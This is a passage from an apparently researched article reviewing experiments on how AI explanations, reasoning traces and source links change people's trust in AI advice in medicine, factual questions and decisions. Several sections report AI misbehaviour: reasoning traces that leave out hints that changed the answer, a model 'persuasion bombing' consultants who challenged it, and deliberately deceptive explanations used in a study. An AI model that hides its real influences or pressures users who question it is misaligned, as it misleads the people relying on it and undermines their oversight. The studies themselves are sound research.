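| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were fairly good at spotting contradictions and made-up claims, and they agreed less with the recommendation when the reasoning contained them. This is evidence against the view that any reasoning persuades people, whatever its quality. Missing steps were much harder to notice. Removing a step raised the share of people who reported an error by only about 24 points, from 15.5% when the reasoning was sound.

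Readers who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much (4.08) as readers of sound reasoning did (4.21). Those who noticed one averaged 3.30. The researchers didn't control who spotted the error, so this difference doesn't establish that spotting it lowered agreement. Someone who already disagrees with a verdict has more reason to look for faults in the argument.

When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt," 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 50.4% when it used tentative words such as "might" and "perhaps." Agreement and trust barely changed. A confident tone seems to make people check less without making the verdict more persuasive.

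Park and colleagues asked people directly about errors before asking anything else, so people using an assistant at work may notice fewer errors. The experiment also had no group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so it can show which flaws people notice, but not whether they would have been better off with the verdict alone.

### Arguing with the model, or declining its explanation

A person who does notice a problem can ask the model about it. Chen and colleagues suggest letting users interrupt to ask whether the AI's reasoning accounts for something they know. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, suggests that this can backfire. Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that when consultants challenged an analysis, the model defended it more strongly instead of reconsidering, appealing to logic, emotion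 and its own credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model flooded them with data and analyses they had not requested.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing." One of them, Hila Lifshitz, told MIT Sloan that it compromises "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture," the practice of having a person check an AI's work. The evidence about the model's replies doesn't support so strong a claim. To measure how much those replies changed consultants' minds, researchers would need to compare them with a neutral response to the same challenge. A model should also sometimes defend its answer, because the person challenging it may be wrong. Its defense is troubling when the answer is a mistake, particularly if it treats new information from the user as an objection to overcome.

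In most of these experiments, people had no choice about seeing the reasoning, but many decline to see it when they can. In the main experiment described by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, people played loan officers dividing a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how the AI had reached them.

Some of this was avoidance. Participants who earned more when the loan was repaid were more likely to want the score and less likely to want the explanation, especially if they knew the explanation might involve race or gender. In a version that emphasized checking for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people with neutral pay. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. So people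 may skip an explanation when it would reveal something uncomfortable.

Explanations can also make people follow an AI less. In a 2022 MIT Sloan working paper, DeStefano and co-authors describe decision makers who rejected recommendations from an algorithm they could inspect because they overestimated how well they understood how it worked. When they saw only a recommendation, they had no process to find fault with. Reasoning may have had the opposite effect on Chen's participants because they read fluent arguments for a particular decision rather than examining how an algorithm works.

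Explanations of how a recommendation might be unfair may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that they made parole decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations to control the bias in each. Real systems would first have to identify their own bias correctly.

### Is displayed reasoning a disclosure?

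A reasoning trace shows how an AI reached its recommendation only if the text reflects what influenced the AI. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different for current ones, but the R1 result is relevant here because R1 also generated the traces that Palod's participants read.

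Written reasoning can also leave out steps, which is a separate problem from hidden influences. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to look for errors in the reasoning that six models, including GPT-5.2 itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote for 200 moral scenarios. Missing steps were the most common error and the one people were worst at noticing. Some may have been harmless, since a writer can reasonably leave out a step that every reader would fill in.

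Readers can't easily tell a record of the process from a justification written later. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the full traces and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written those arguments after R1 answered.

This matters most when the hidden influence is something the reader would object to. Suppose a hiring model marks candidates down because of their names, but its trace covers only their education and experience. A manager who reads the trace may be less likely to suspect discrimination than one who sees only the recommendation. The political chatbot's card had the opposite effect because it contained information that counted against the adviser. A trace usually consists of reasons in the adviser's favor, so a company can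 show it without revealing anything that would make people more careful.

Reasons can be useful even when they don't show where an answer came from. A manager can check a claim about past hiring decisions against the records, just as a student can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. The text is then a rationale, and its value depends on whether the reader can check it. The records would show the manager that the company had hired someone with the same education and less experience than the rejected candidate in the brief text, but they would not show that the model had responded to a name.

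## Explanations of a medical diagnosis

Patients usually can't check an AI's explanation of a diagnosis the way a hiring manager can check a rationale against company records. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians responded when an AI explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. Written explanations made the public more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Physicians did not follow this pattern. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026, and an article about it from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, describes expertise as a "firewall." Experiments with radiologists and medical students give reasons to doubt that it is so simple.

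### Lay people judging moles

Each lay participant saw photographs of 12 moles and decided whether each was a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless nevus. Half of the images in the pool were melanomas. Participants had first read a tutorial on warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border. The AI classified ten of each person's images correctly and two incorrectly.

Everyone saw the AI's prediction in one of four forms:

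- The prediction with the AI's confidence and no explanation.
- A heat map of the parts of the image that had contributed to the prediction.
- Three similar images with the same diagnosis.
- Written reasons, in a few bullet points.

The written reasons played no part in producing the diagnosis. An image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to explain it to a lay person. They presented wrong diagnoses to GPT-4V in the same way as right ones. They also instructed it to list only criteria it was certain of and to say nothing else, which excluded any doubts.

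Half the participants judged each image alone and then again with the AI's help. The other half saw the AI's prediction from the start and then judged again with it hidden. Only the first arrangement produces an unaided score, which is the baseline for these changes in accuracy:

| Shown to lay people | AI right (points) | AI wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
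| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Adding written reasons to the prediction produced a gain of 4.8 points when the AI was right and a loss of 6.5 points when it was wrong. These figures are the differences between the last row and the first. Columbia DBMI gives the last row, about 13% and 21%, as the effect of the explanations, but most of each change also appeared when people saw only a prediction.

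None of the explanations reduced the harm from wrong advice. The ones that helped most when the AI was right also hurt most when it was wrong, as one would expect if they made people follow the AI more without helping them judge its advice.

### How accurate the AI has to be

In the break-even formula, *a* is 4.8 and *b* is 6.5, so

*p* = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 58%

Written reasons therefore help lay people on average if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83.3% of the time, so the expected gain from adding reasons is 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = 2.9 points. That matches the difference in the overall results, where accuracy rose by 7.7 points with written reasons and 4.8 points with the prediction alone.

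Using the AI is better than judging alone if the AI is right more than 61% of the time with written reasons (21.1/34.5), or more than 63% without them.

The 58% break-even point is a rough estimate. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues put the loss from written reasons when the AI was wrong at 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 13.7 to a gain of 1.3. A loss of 13.7 would raise the break-even point to about 73%. Neither the gain on right advice nor the loss on wrong advice was statistically significant on its own, and the overall 2.9-point advantage could also be due to chance (p = .102). The evidence is stronger that written reasons widened the gap between people's results with right and wrong advice (p = .032), which measures how closely they followed the AI.

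If the estimates are right and lay people judge 1,000 images with this AI, adding written reasons produces about 40 more correct answers on the 833 images the AI gets right and 11 fewer on the 167 it gets wrong. The explanations help on average, but the people those 11 images came from are worse off. The overall effect is harmful if losing a correct answer matters more than about four times as much as gaining one.

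That is plausible for melanoma, because someone who wrongly believes a cancer is harmless may delay treatment, while a false alarm may only lead to a visit to the doctor. Averaged over all four forms, the AI's help raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by 0.5 points on melanomas, a gain that could easily be chance. So the benefit was mostly fewer false alarms. It would also be unwise to apply the average to ordinary life, where far fewer than half of the moles people worry about are melanomas.

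### Accurate observations, wrong diagnosis

One of the misleading cases was an irregular but harmless mole that the AI had called a melanoma. The written explanation, "The shape of one half does not match the other half," was a fair description of the mole. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included made-up clinical signs, but often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see.

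A lay reader who checks that explanation against the photograph will see that the mole is asymmetrical, which the tutorial had taught participants is a warning sign. That is the only check they can make. Because they don't know how often harmless moles are also asymmetrical, they can't tell how much the asymmetry should count, so checking the explanation does little to protect them from being misled.

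Vague explanations may persuade lay people even more. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the published study, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The 2025 preprint supports a narrower claim, that poor written explanations persuaded lay people more than poor visual ones. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. Among the poorly rated explanations, when the AI was right, written reasons raised lay accuracy by about 12 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images. These results don't show that vague text persuaded people more than precise text.

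A written explanation can describe an image well and still argue for the wrong diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, even written reasons that the dermatologists had rated highly lowered accuracy by 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did.

### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of various skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without the AI's help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time.

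Clinicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written reasons, the smallest gain of the four. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the interval for the 8.1-point difference (−20.7 to 4.4) includes zero, so the difference may be due to chance.

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by about 2 points at most, whatever the AI showed them. The gains therefore came almost entirely from images that the AI got right. On those images, accuracy rose by roughly 35 points with the prediction alone and 22 with written reasons.

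To show that physicians resisted the AI's errors, as Xu and colleagues conclude, they would need to report how often physicians adopted its wrong diagnosis. The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would score zero both times. Lay people, however, chose between two answers, so every switch to wrong advice lowered their accuracy.

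The 320 medical students given the same task were more likely than physicians to be "deferential," by about 7 points after adjustment (p = .037). People who knew more about skin disease were also less deferential. This comparison removes the difference in task, but it counts people as deferential if they got no answer right when the AI was wrong, so even someone who ignored the AI completely but knew little dermatology would usually be counted as deferential.

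The same flaw affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before seeing any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). Weak performers are more likely to misjudge the AI's two wrong cases without its help. They may also be easier to mislead, but this measure can't show it.

Written reasons did help physicians know when to be confident. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was almost zero (0.08) without AI and 0.49 with written reasons. In lay people, written reasons weakened that correlation when the AI was wrong.

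#### Seeing the AI's answer first

Showing the AI's prediction before people had formed their own view raised the share of lay people who were deferential by an average of 8.4 percentage points, although the increases weren't significant after adjustment. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the share rose by 19 points, a difference of about four people, since the 153 physicians were spread over eight versions of the experiment.

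The order made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group. The two orders are hard to compare, though, because they also differed in whether the AI's answer was still visible at the final judgment. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and their results don't suggest that doing so lowers accuracy much.

### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

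Explanations looked much more useful in a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a brief clinical description and at least one CT or MRI scan, making 2,020 diagnoses in all. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

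- A standard answer, with a diagnosis and little or no explanation.
- A differential diagnosis, which ranked five possible diagnoses and gave a short justification for each.
- A "chain-of-thought" explanation, which gave one diagnosis and the reasons for it step by step.

| Format | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (points) | Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
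|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct. For the differential, the figures refer to the diagnosis at the top of the list.

Only the step-by-step format clearly beat working without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It also beat the standard answer by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the differential diagnosis by 9.7 points.

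Spitzer and colleagues say that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with a differential diagnosis, but not with the standard answer, which had hardly any explanation. Radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, no less often than with the standard answer. The advantage over the standard answer seems to come from cases in which the AI was right.

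Part of the 7.2-point gain in accuracy comes from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to explain step by step also changed some of its diagnoses, and it got one more of the 20 cases right than it did with the standard prompt. Radiologists were right about 90% of the time when the AI was right and at most about 70% of the time when it was wrong, so one more correct case would add roughly 1 to 4.5 points to their accuracy.

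The researchers tried to separate the effect of the reasons from that of the diagnosis. When they adjusted for whether the AI was right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasons than with the standard answer. But on cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 89.6% with the standard answer and 95.8% with the differential, and step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. That comparison leaves out many cases, so it is weak evidence that the reasons made no difference. Each group also had only about 25 radiologists, so chance differences in skill could have affected the results.

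Radiologists shown the differential matched the AI's wrong diagnoses at a high rate, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so people are less likely to think of a sixth. However, the AI was wrong about more cases in this format, and those cases might have misled anyone. The radiologists also gave no diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so some who matched its errors might have made the same mistakes without it.

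### Medical students choosing a drug

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 Chinese medical students each considered 15 cases with five possible medications. For each case, they divided 100 percentage points among the medications before and after seeing GPT-4o's advice, which came with or without an explanation. They earned more for putting more points on the right drug. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, and the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions in a pretest.

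When the AI was right, students who saw explanations put an average of 93.7% on the right drug, compared with 87.4% for those who saw only the advice. When it was wrong, the averages were 9.4% with explanations and 14.3% without. So *a* is 6.3 points, *b* is 4.9, and explanations help on average when the AI is right more than about 44% of the time. At the AI's actual accuracy, the net gain was 3.3 points.

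The average conceals a large difference between students who started with the right answer and those who didn't:

| Student's first choice | Effect of explanation, AI right | Effect of explanation, AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.6 points | −14.4 points | 96% |
| Wrong | +13.9 points | −1.3 points | 9% |

A student who already has the right answer gains almost nothing from an explanation that agrees with it, but can lose a lot from one that argues for a different answer. The AI would need to be right in 96% of such cases for explanations to help these students on balance. It is probably right more often in these cases than in general, since questions that students find easy are likely to be easier for the AI too. But students don't know in advance whether their answer is right, so they can't use this table to decide when to read the explanation.

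Wrong advice caused most of the harm even without an explanation. Students whose first choice had been the right drug put only 35.7% on it after seeing unexplained wrong advice, and explanations lowered this to 21.3%.

Adding probabilities to the advice, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, did not visibly protect students. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the harm worse, but the difference of 3.5 points is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

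Their results also seem to count against the idea that expertise protects people from being misled. Among students who were above average in competence but below average in confidence, explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, from 22.4% to 10.0%. The less competent lost only 3 or 4 points, but they started at around 10%, so they too had little to lose. The difference between more and less competent students was not statistically significant when the AI was wrong. The experiment shows that competent students can be misled, but not that competence makes people easier to mislead.

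### Does expertise explain the difference?

Putting the results on the same footing makes the contrast between doctors and lay people less clear. These are the effects of adding written reasons to an AI's advice, using adjusted estimates for the two groups in the skin study:

| Experiment | Readers | AI right (points) | AI wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | +5.1 | −6.2 |
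| Xu and colleagues | Physicians | −10.0 | +2.8 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | +6.3 | −4.9 |

The physicians' interval for wrong advice runs from a loss of 9.3 points to a gain of 14.9. This includes the loss estimated for lay people, so the experiment doesn't establish that written reasons mislead physicians less than lay people. The contrast is larger when the AI was right, because physicians seem to have gained less from its advice when it gave reasons. If physicians are more skeptical of written arguments, they would reject some good advice along with the bad.

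Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasons, while primary care physicians appeared to do worst with written ones. Skill at the particular task might explain this difference, though job title can't. The physicians were rarely right on their own, whereas radiologists without AI got 77.6% of the cases in the restricted comparison right. An explanation is easier to evaluate for someone who could nearly have made the diagnosis. The radiologists also had a clinical history to compare with the AI's reasons, while the physicians had only a photograph.

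The text also differed. The physicians saw a few bullet points in which GPT-4V justified another model's diagnosis, while the radiologists saw GPT-4's long explanation of its own diagnosis. The step-by-step example that Spitzer and colleagues print is also a justification rather than reasoning that leads to a diagnosis, because it opens with the diagnosis and then lists findings that support it.

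Format may matter as much as expertise. Radiologists of similar experience matched the AI's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with one format and 63% to 80% of the time with another. Even allowing for harder cases in the second group, it is unsafe to assume that specialists will catch an AI's mistakes regardless of format.

Research on clinicians more broadly favors explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, counted 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on clinicians' decisions, of which it classed 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no impact and one as negative. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points compared with an AI that gave none. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, which tested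 AI help in recognizing genetic syndromes from faces, found a limited impact on diagnosis.

Some of those positive results may have occurred only because the AI was usually right. Its accuracy was above the break-even point in both experiments where that point can be calculated. If the skin AI were right 95% of the time and nothing else changed, written reasons would raise lay people's accuracy by 4.2 points instead of 2.9. But the explanation would be just as likely as before to mislead the one person in 20 who received a wrong diagnosis.

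## Explanations and sources in answers to questions

A patient who reads that a mole is asymmetrical can't tell how much the asymmetry matters. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question may be better able to judge the answer, because the chatbot can link to a page that contains it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations and links help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links made them agree less with wrong answers and, if anything, more with right ones.

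### Links and explanations had different effects

The 308 American participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question they saw an answer from "Theta," a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Some answers came alone, and others with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

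| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Rated the justification of right answers (1–7) | Rated the justification of wrong answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which explains why bare wrong answers persuaded more people than bare right ones.

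Adding an explanation to an answer raised people's agreement with the AI by 11.0 points when the AI was right and 4.6 points when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, explanations improve accuracy on average if the AI is right more than about 29% of the time. Links improved people's accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong, so they have no break-even point.

The 11-point rise is statistically significant, but the 4.6-point rise is only about one and a half standard errors if the responses were independent. For links, the 10-point fall in agreement with wrong answers is nearly three standard errors, and the 6.2-point rise for right answers is less than two. So the study shows fairly clearly that links reduced over-reliance, and less clearly that explanations increased it.

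Explanations and links worked differently because an explanation comes from the same system as the answer and is written to support it. Kim and colleagues generated their explanations by asking ChatGPT why an answer was correct, whether or not it was. Participants rated the explanations for right and wrong answers about equally good, at 5.52 and 5.51. A link leads to a page that wasn't written to defend the chatbot's answer, and when links were present, the ratings for right and wrong answers differed more.

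For example, in a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One question involved putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each square after that. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first and found the mistake only after checking sources. An explanation of the doubling would not have helped, because every step can be correct even if the board size is wrong.

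Sometimes an explanation did expose the error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and people may have found those wrong answers less believable anyway.

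Links reduced the AI's influence mainly where it was wrong, so this experiment showed no sign of a tradeoff between showing sources and being persuasive when right. When people saw a right answer on its own, 71.4% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28.2% when it came with an explanation. The drop was about as large for wrong answers. Explanations therefore reduced engagement if it is measured by the number of replies, although people seem to have stopped asking because they were satisfied.

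#### Most people never opened a link

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people without links. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with.

The links were also better than users can always expect. They came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the researchers found that the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The researchers cite other work in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support. A link to such a source could make an answer seem more credible, and a reader who doesn't click it wouldn't notice the mismatch.

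Commercial assistants often give an explanation along with links. Adding an explanation to links raised users' agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7, so users are more accurate with both than with links alone if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, adding explanations would raise users' accuracy by about 5.7 points, but users would also accept about four more of the 50 wrong answers in every 1,000.

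### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from being right, though not necessarily consciously. This could explain why so few people open a link that could show them the answer. It could also explain why most earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, a result some researchers blamed on cognitive biases. In reading comprehension, for example, checking an AI's explanation can take as much work as reading the passage, so the explanation saves no effort.

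The idea can be put in a simple formula. Suppose a right answer is worth *v* to the user, the AI is right with probability *p*, and checking always reveals the truth at a cost *c*. Relying on the AI is worth *pv* on average, and checking is worth *v* − *c*. Checking is therefore the better choice when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*v*

If a right answer is worth $1 and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking the AI's answer is worthwhile when it takes less than 20 cents' worth of effort. Suppose solving a hard maze takes 50 cents' worth of effort and following an explanation of the route takes 10. People will then check the answer if the AI explains it and trust it blindly if the AI doesn't. An explanation makes no difference if the maze is easy and takes only 10 cents' worth of effort to solve, or if the explanation is as hard to follow as the maze is to solve.

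Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people over-relied on the AI about equally with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, especially when they were easier to understand. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In the last experiment, people assigned a higher monetary value to explanations that were easy to follow and to explanations for hard mazes.

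Kim's participants received $3.75 however many questions they got right, so they had little to gain from opening a link. But if they were already reading the explanation, they could find a contradiction without extra effort.

By the same formula, if the AI in the example above is right 99% of the time, checking its answer is worth only one cent of effort. A user who stops checking a very accurate assistant may be making a sensible choice, but explanations then won't help that user catch the remaining errors.

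### Newer tests of the idea

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested whether leaving out part of an explanation makes people think harder. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. This supports Vasconcelos and colleagues, because a full explanation makes a suggested path or correction easier to check than a partial one does.

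Pushing people to think about an AI's explanations can still help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs that did this with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the explanations, but according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also made people follow right advice less. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that wants people to come back has a reason not to use them.

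#### Logic problems and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with university students. In two of them, students chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the third, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers picked six questions that the AI got right and four that it got wrong.

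| Shown with the AI's LSAT answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. They were the only kind of help that made students more accurate than the AI.

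On the visual puzzles, written explanations brought no such gain. Students working alone solved 24.6% of them. With the AI's answer they solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding an explanation, a heat map or probabilities made no significant difference. In the other visual study, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and the explanation afterward. The explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a 5-point scale, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

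In a study by Cohen, Feng and Bloch, students corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors on the visual puzzles when they saw a written explanation, compared with 37.5% when they saw probabilities. But the differences between formats narrowly missed significance in the current version of the paper (p = .055), so the study doesn't establish that explanations hurt. The researchers had written in an earlier abstract that explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's errors.

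The cost-benefit account plausibly explains the contrast. A student can compare an argument in words directly with an LSAT question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but they also changed the AI model and the quality of the explanations between the tasks, so they can't isolate the cause.

The LSAT result needs to be replicated. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting errors, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. The result also conflicts with the much larger experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which reasoning summaries did not help people solve similar problems. Explanations written for the reader may work better than reasoning summaries, but the difference between a 24-point gain and no gain is large.

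There is also a risk of using the effort of checking to explain any result. If explanations help, one can say that checking was easy, and if they don't, that it was hard. The maze experiments avoided this by deliberately varying how hard checking was. Cohen and colleagues didn't measure the effort of checking, so their results are consistent with the account but aren't a strong test of it.

### Pointing out what to check

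Another approach is to show people where an answer lacks support. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches them with evidence in the papers, and marks claims that have no support. The interface also lists relevant claims that the answer left out.

Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail for one task and ordinary source citations for another. In each, they edited an AI-written draft of about 300 words. They trusted the AI less with PaperTrail, rating their trust 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 with ordinary citations. But they kept about as much of the draft, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations on a scale where 1 means no edits. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

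Even when people can see that a claim lacks support, reading the paper and rewriting the paragraph takes just as long. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, used a slow system, and were unpaid. One said the time limit made them depend on the AI more. With so few participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate change in editing. It also measured how much people edited, not whether they fixed the errors, and people are right to leave accurate sentences alone.

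A short warning takes less effort to use. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One drew on relevant documents, and the other on weaker ones or on the model's memory alone. People favored the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first, and in 165 after seeing truthful notes about each answer's sources or gaps.

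That is a large shift, but only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 judgments. Weak answers also carried explicit notes that they had no traceable origin or might miss important points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people heed warnings than that they check evidence themselves. Participants often dismissed sources on matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

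Giving reasons against an answer is another way to prompt doubt. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. AI-written reasons shifted the ratings whether they argued for the answer, against it or both. This is hard to explain with the cost-benefit account, since people should be able to check claims about everyday life easily. But a shift isn't necessarily a mistake, because a good argument can reveal something a person had overlooked. In Palod's small experiment, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers, which is more direct evidence that this format could help.

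### What people do in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs of checking in ordinary chatbot use. They analyzed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of conversations, the latest from October 2025. In 368,644 of these exchanges, a user replied to an answer that contained something checkable. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases and moved on in the rest.

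Users who moved on may have checked elsewhere or already known that the answer was right. Biswas and Lin also left out answers that got no reply, so their figures don't measure how often people gave up on the chatbot. Much of the questioning came from a minority of conversations. In conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the most skeptical tenth questioned at least about 70% of answers.

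The chatbots gave users little they could check. About 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a small manual check suggested that a third of the answers flagged by the software made no such appeal. After correcting for this, about 16 answers appealed to authority for every one that contained a link. Some links may have disappeared when people exported their conversations, and current assistants may provide more.

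In real conversations, users questioned answers with links more often than answers without them, but in Kim's experiment, links reduced the share of people who had a follow-up question. The conversations don't show whether links caused the questioning, because a chatbot may be more likely to include one when the topic is disputed or the user has already expressed doubt. In some settings, visible reasoning traces were also associated with more objections than requests for support, but the pattern reversed between the two collections.

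### False reasons also persuade

In Kim's experiment, the AI's wrong answers were ordinary factual mistakes. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that deliberately defended falsehoods. In this study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called each headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. Half saw only this verdict, and half also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half the AI's verdicts were wrong.

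One false headline announced that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, would hold an "Abort-a-Palooza." The deceptive explanation said the organization was launching a national bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. These details sound as if a reporter might have looked them up, and a reader can't tell from the text that no reporter did.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 points. Deceptive explanations also reduced belief in true headlines more than wrong verdicts alone did.

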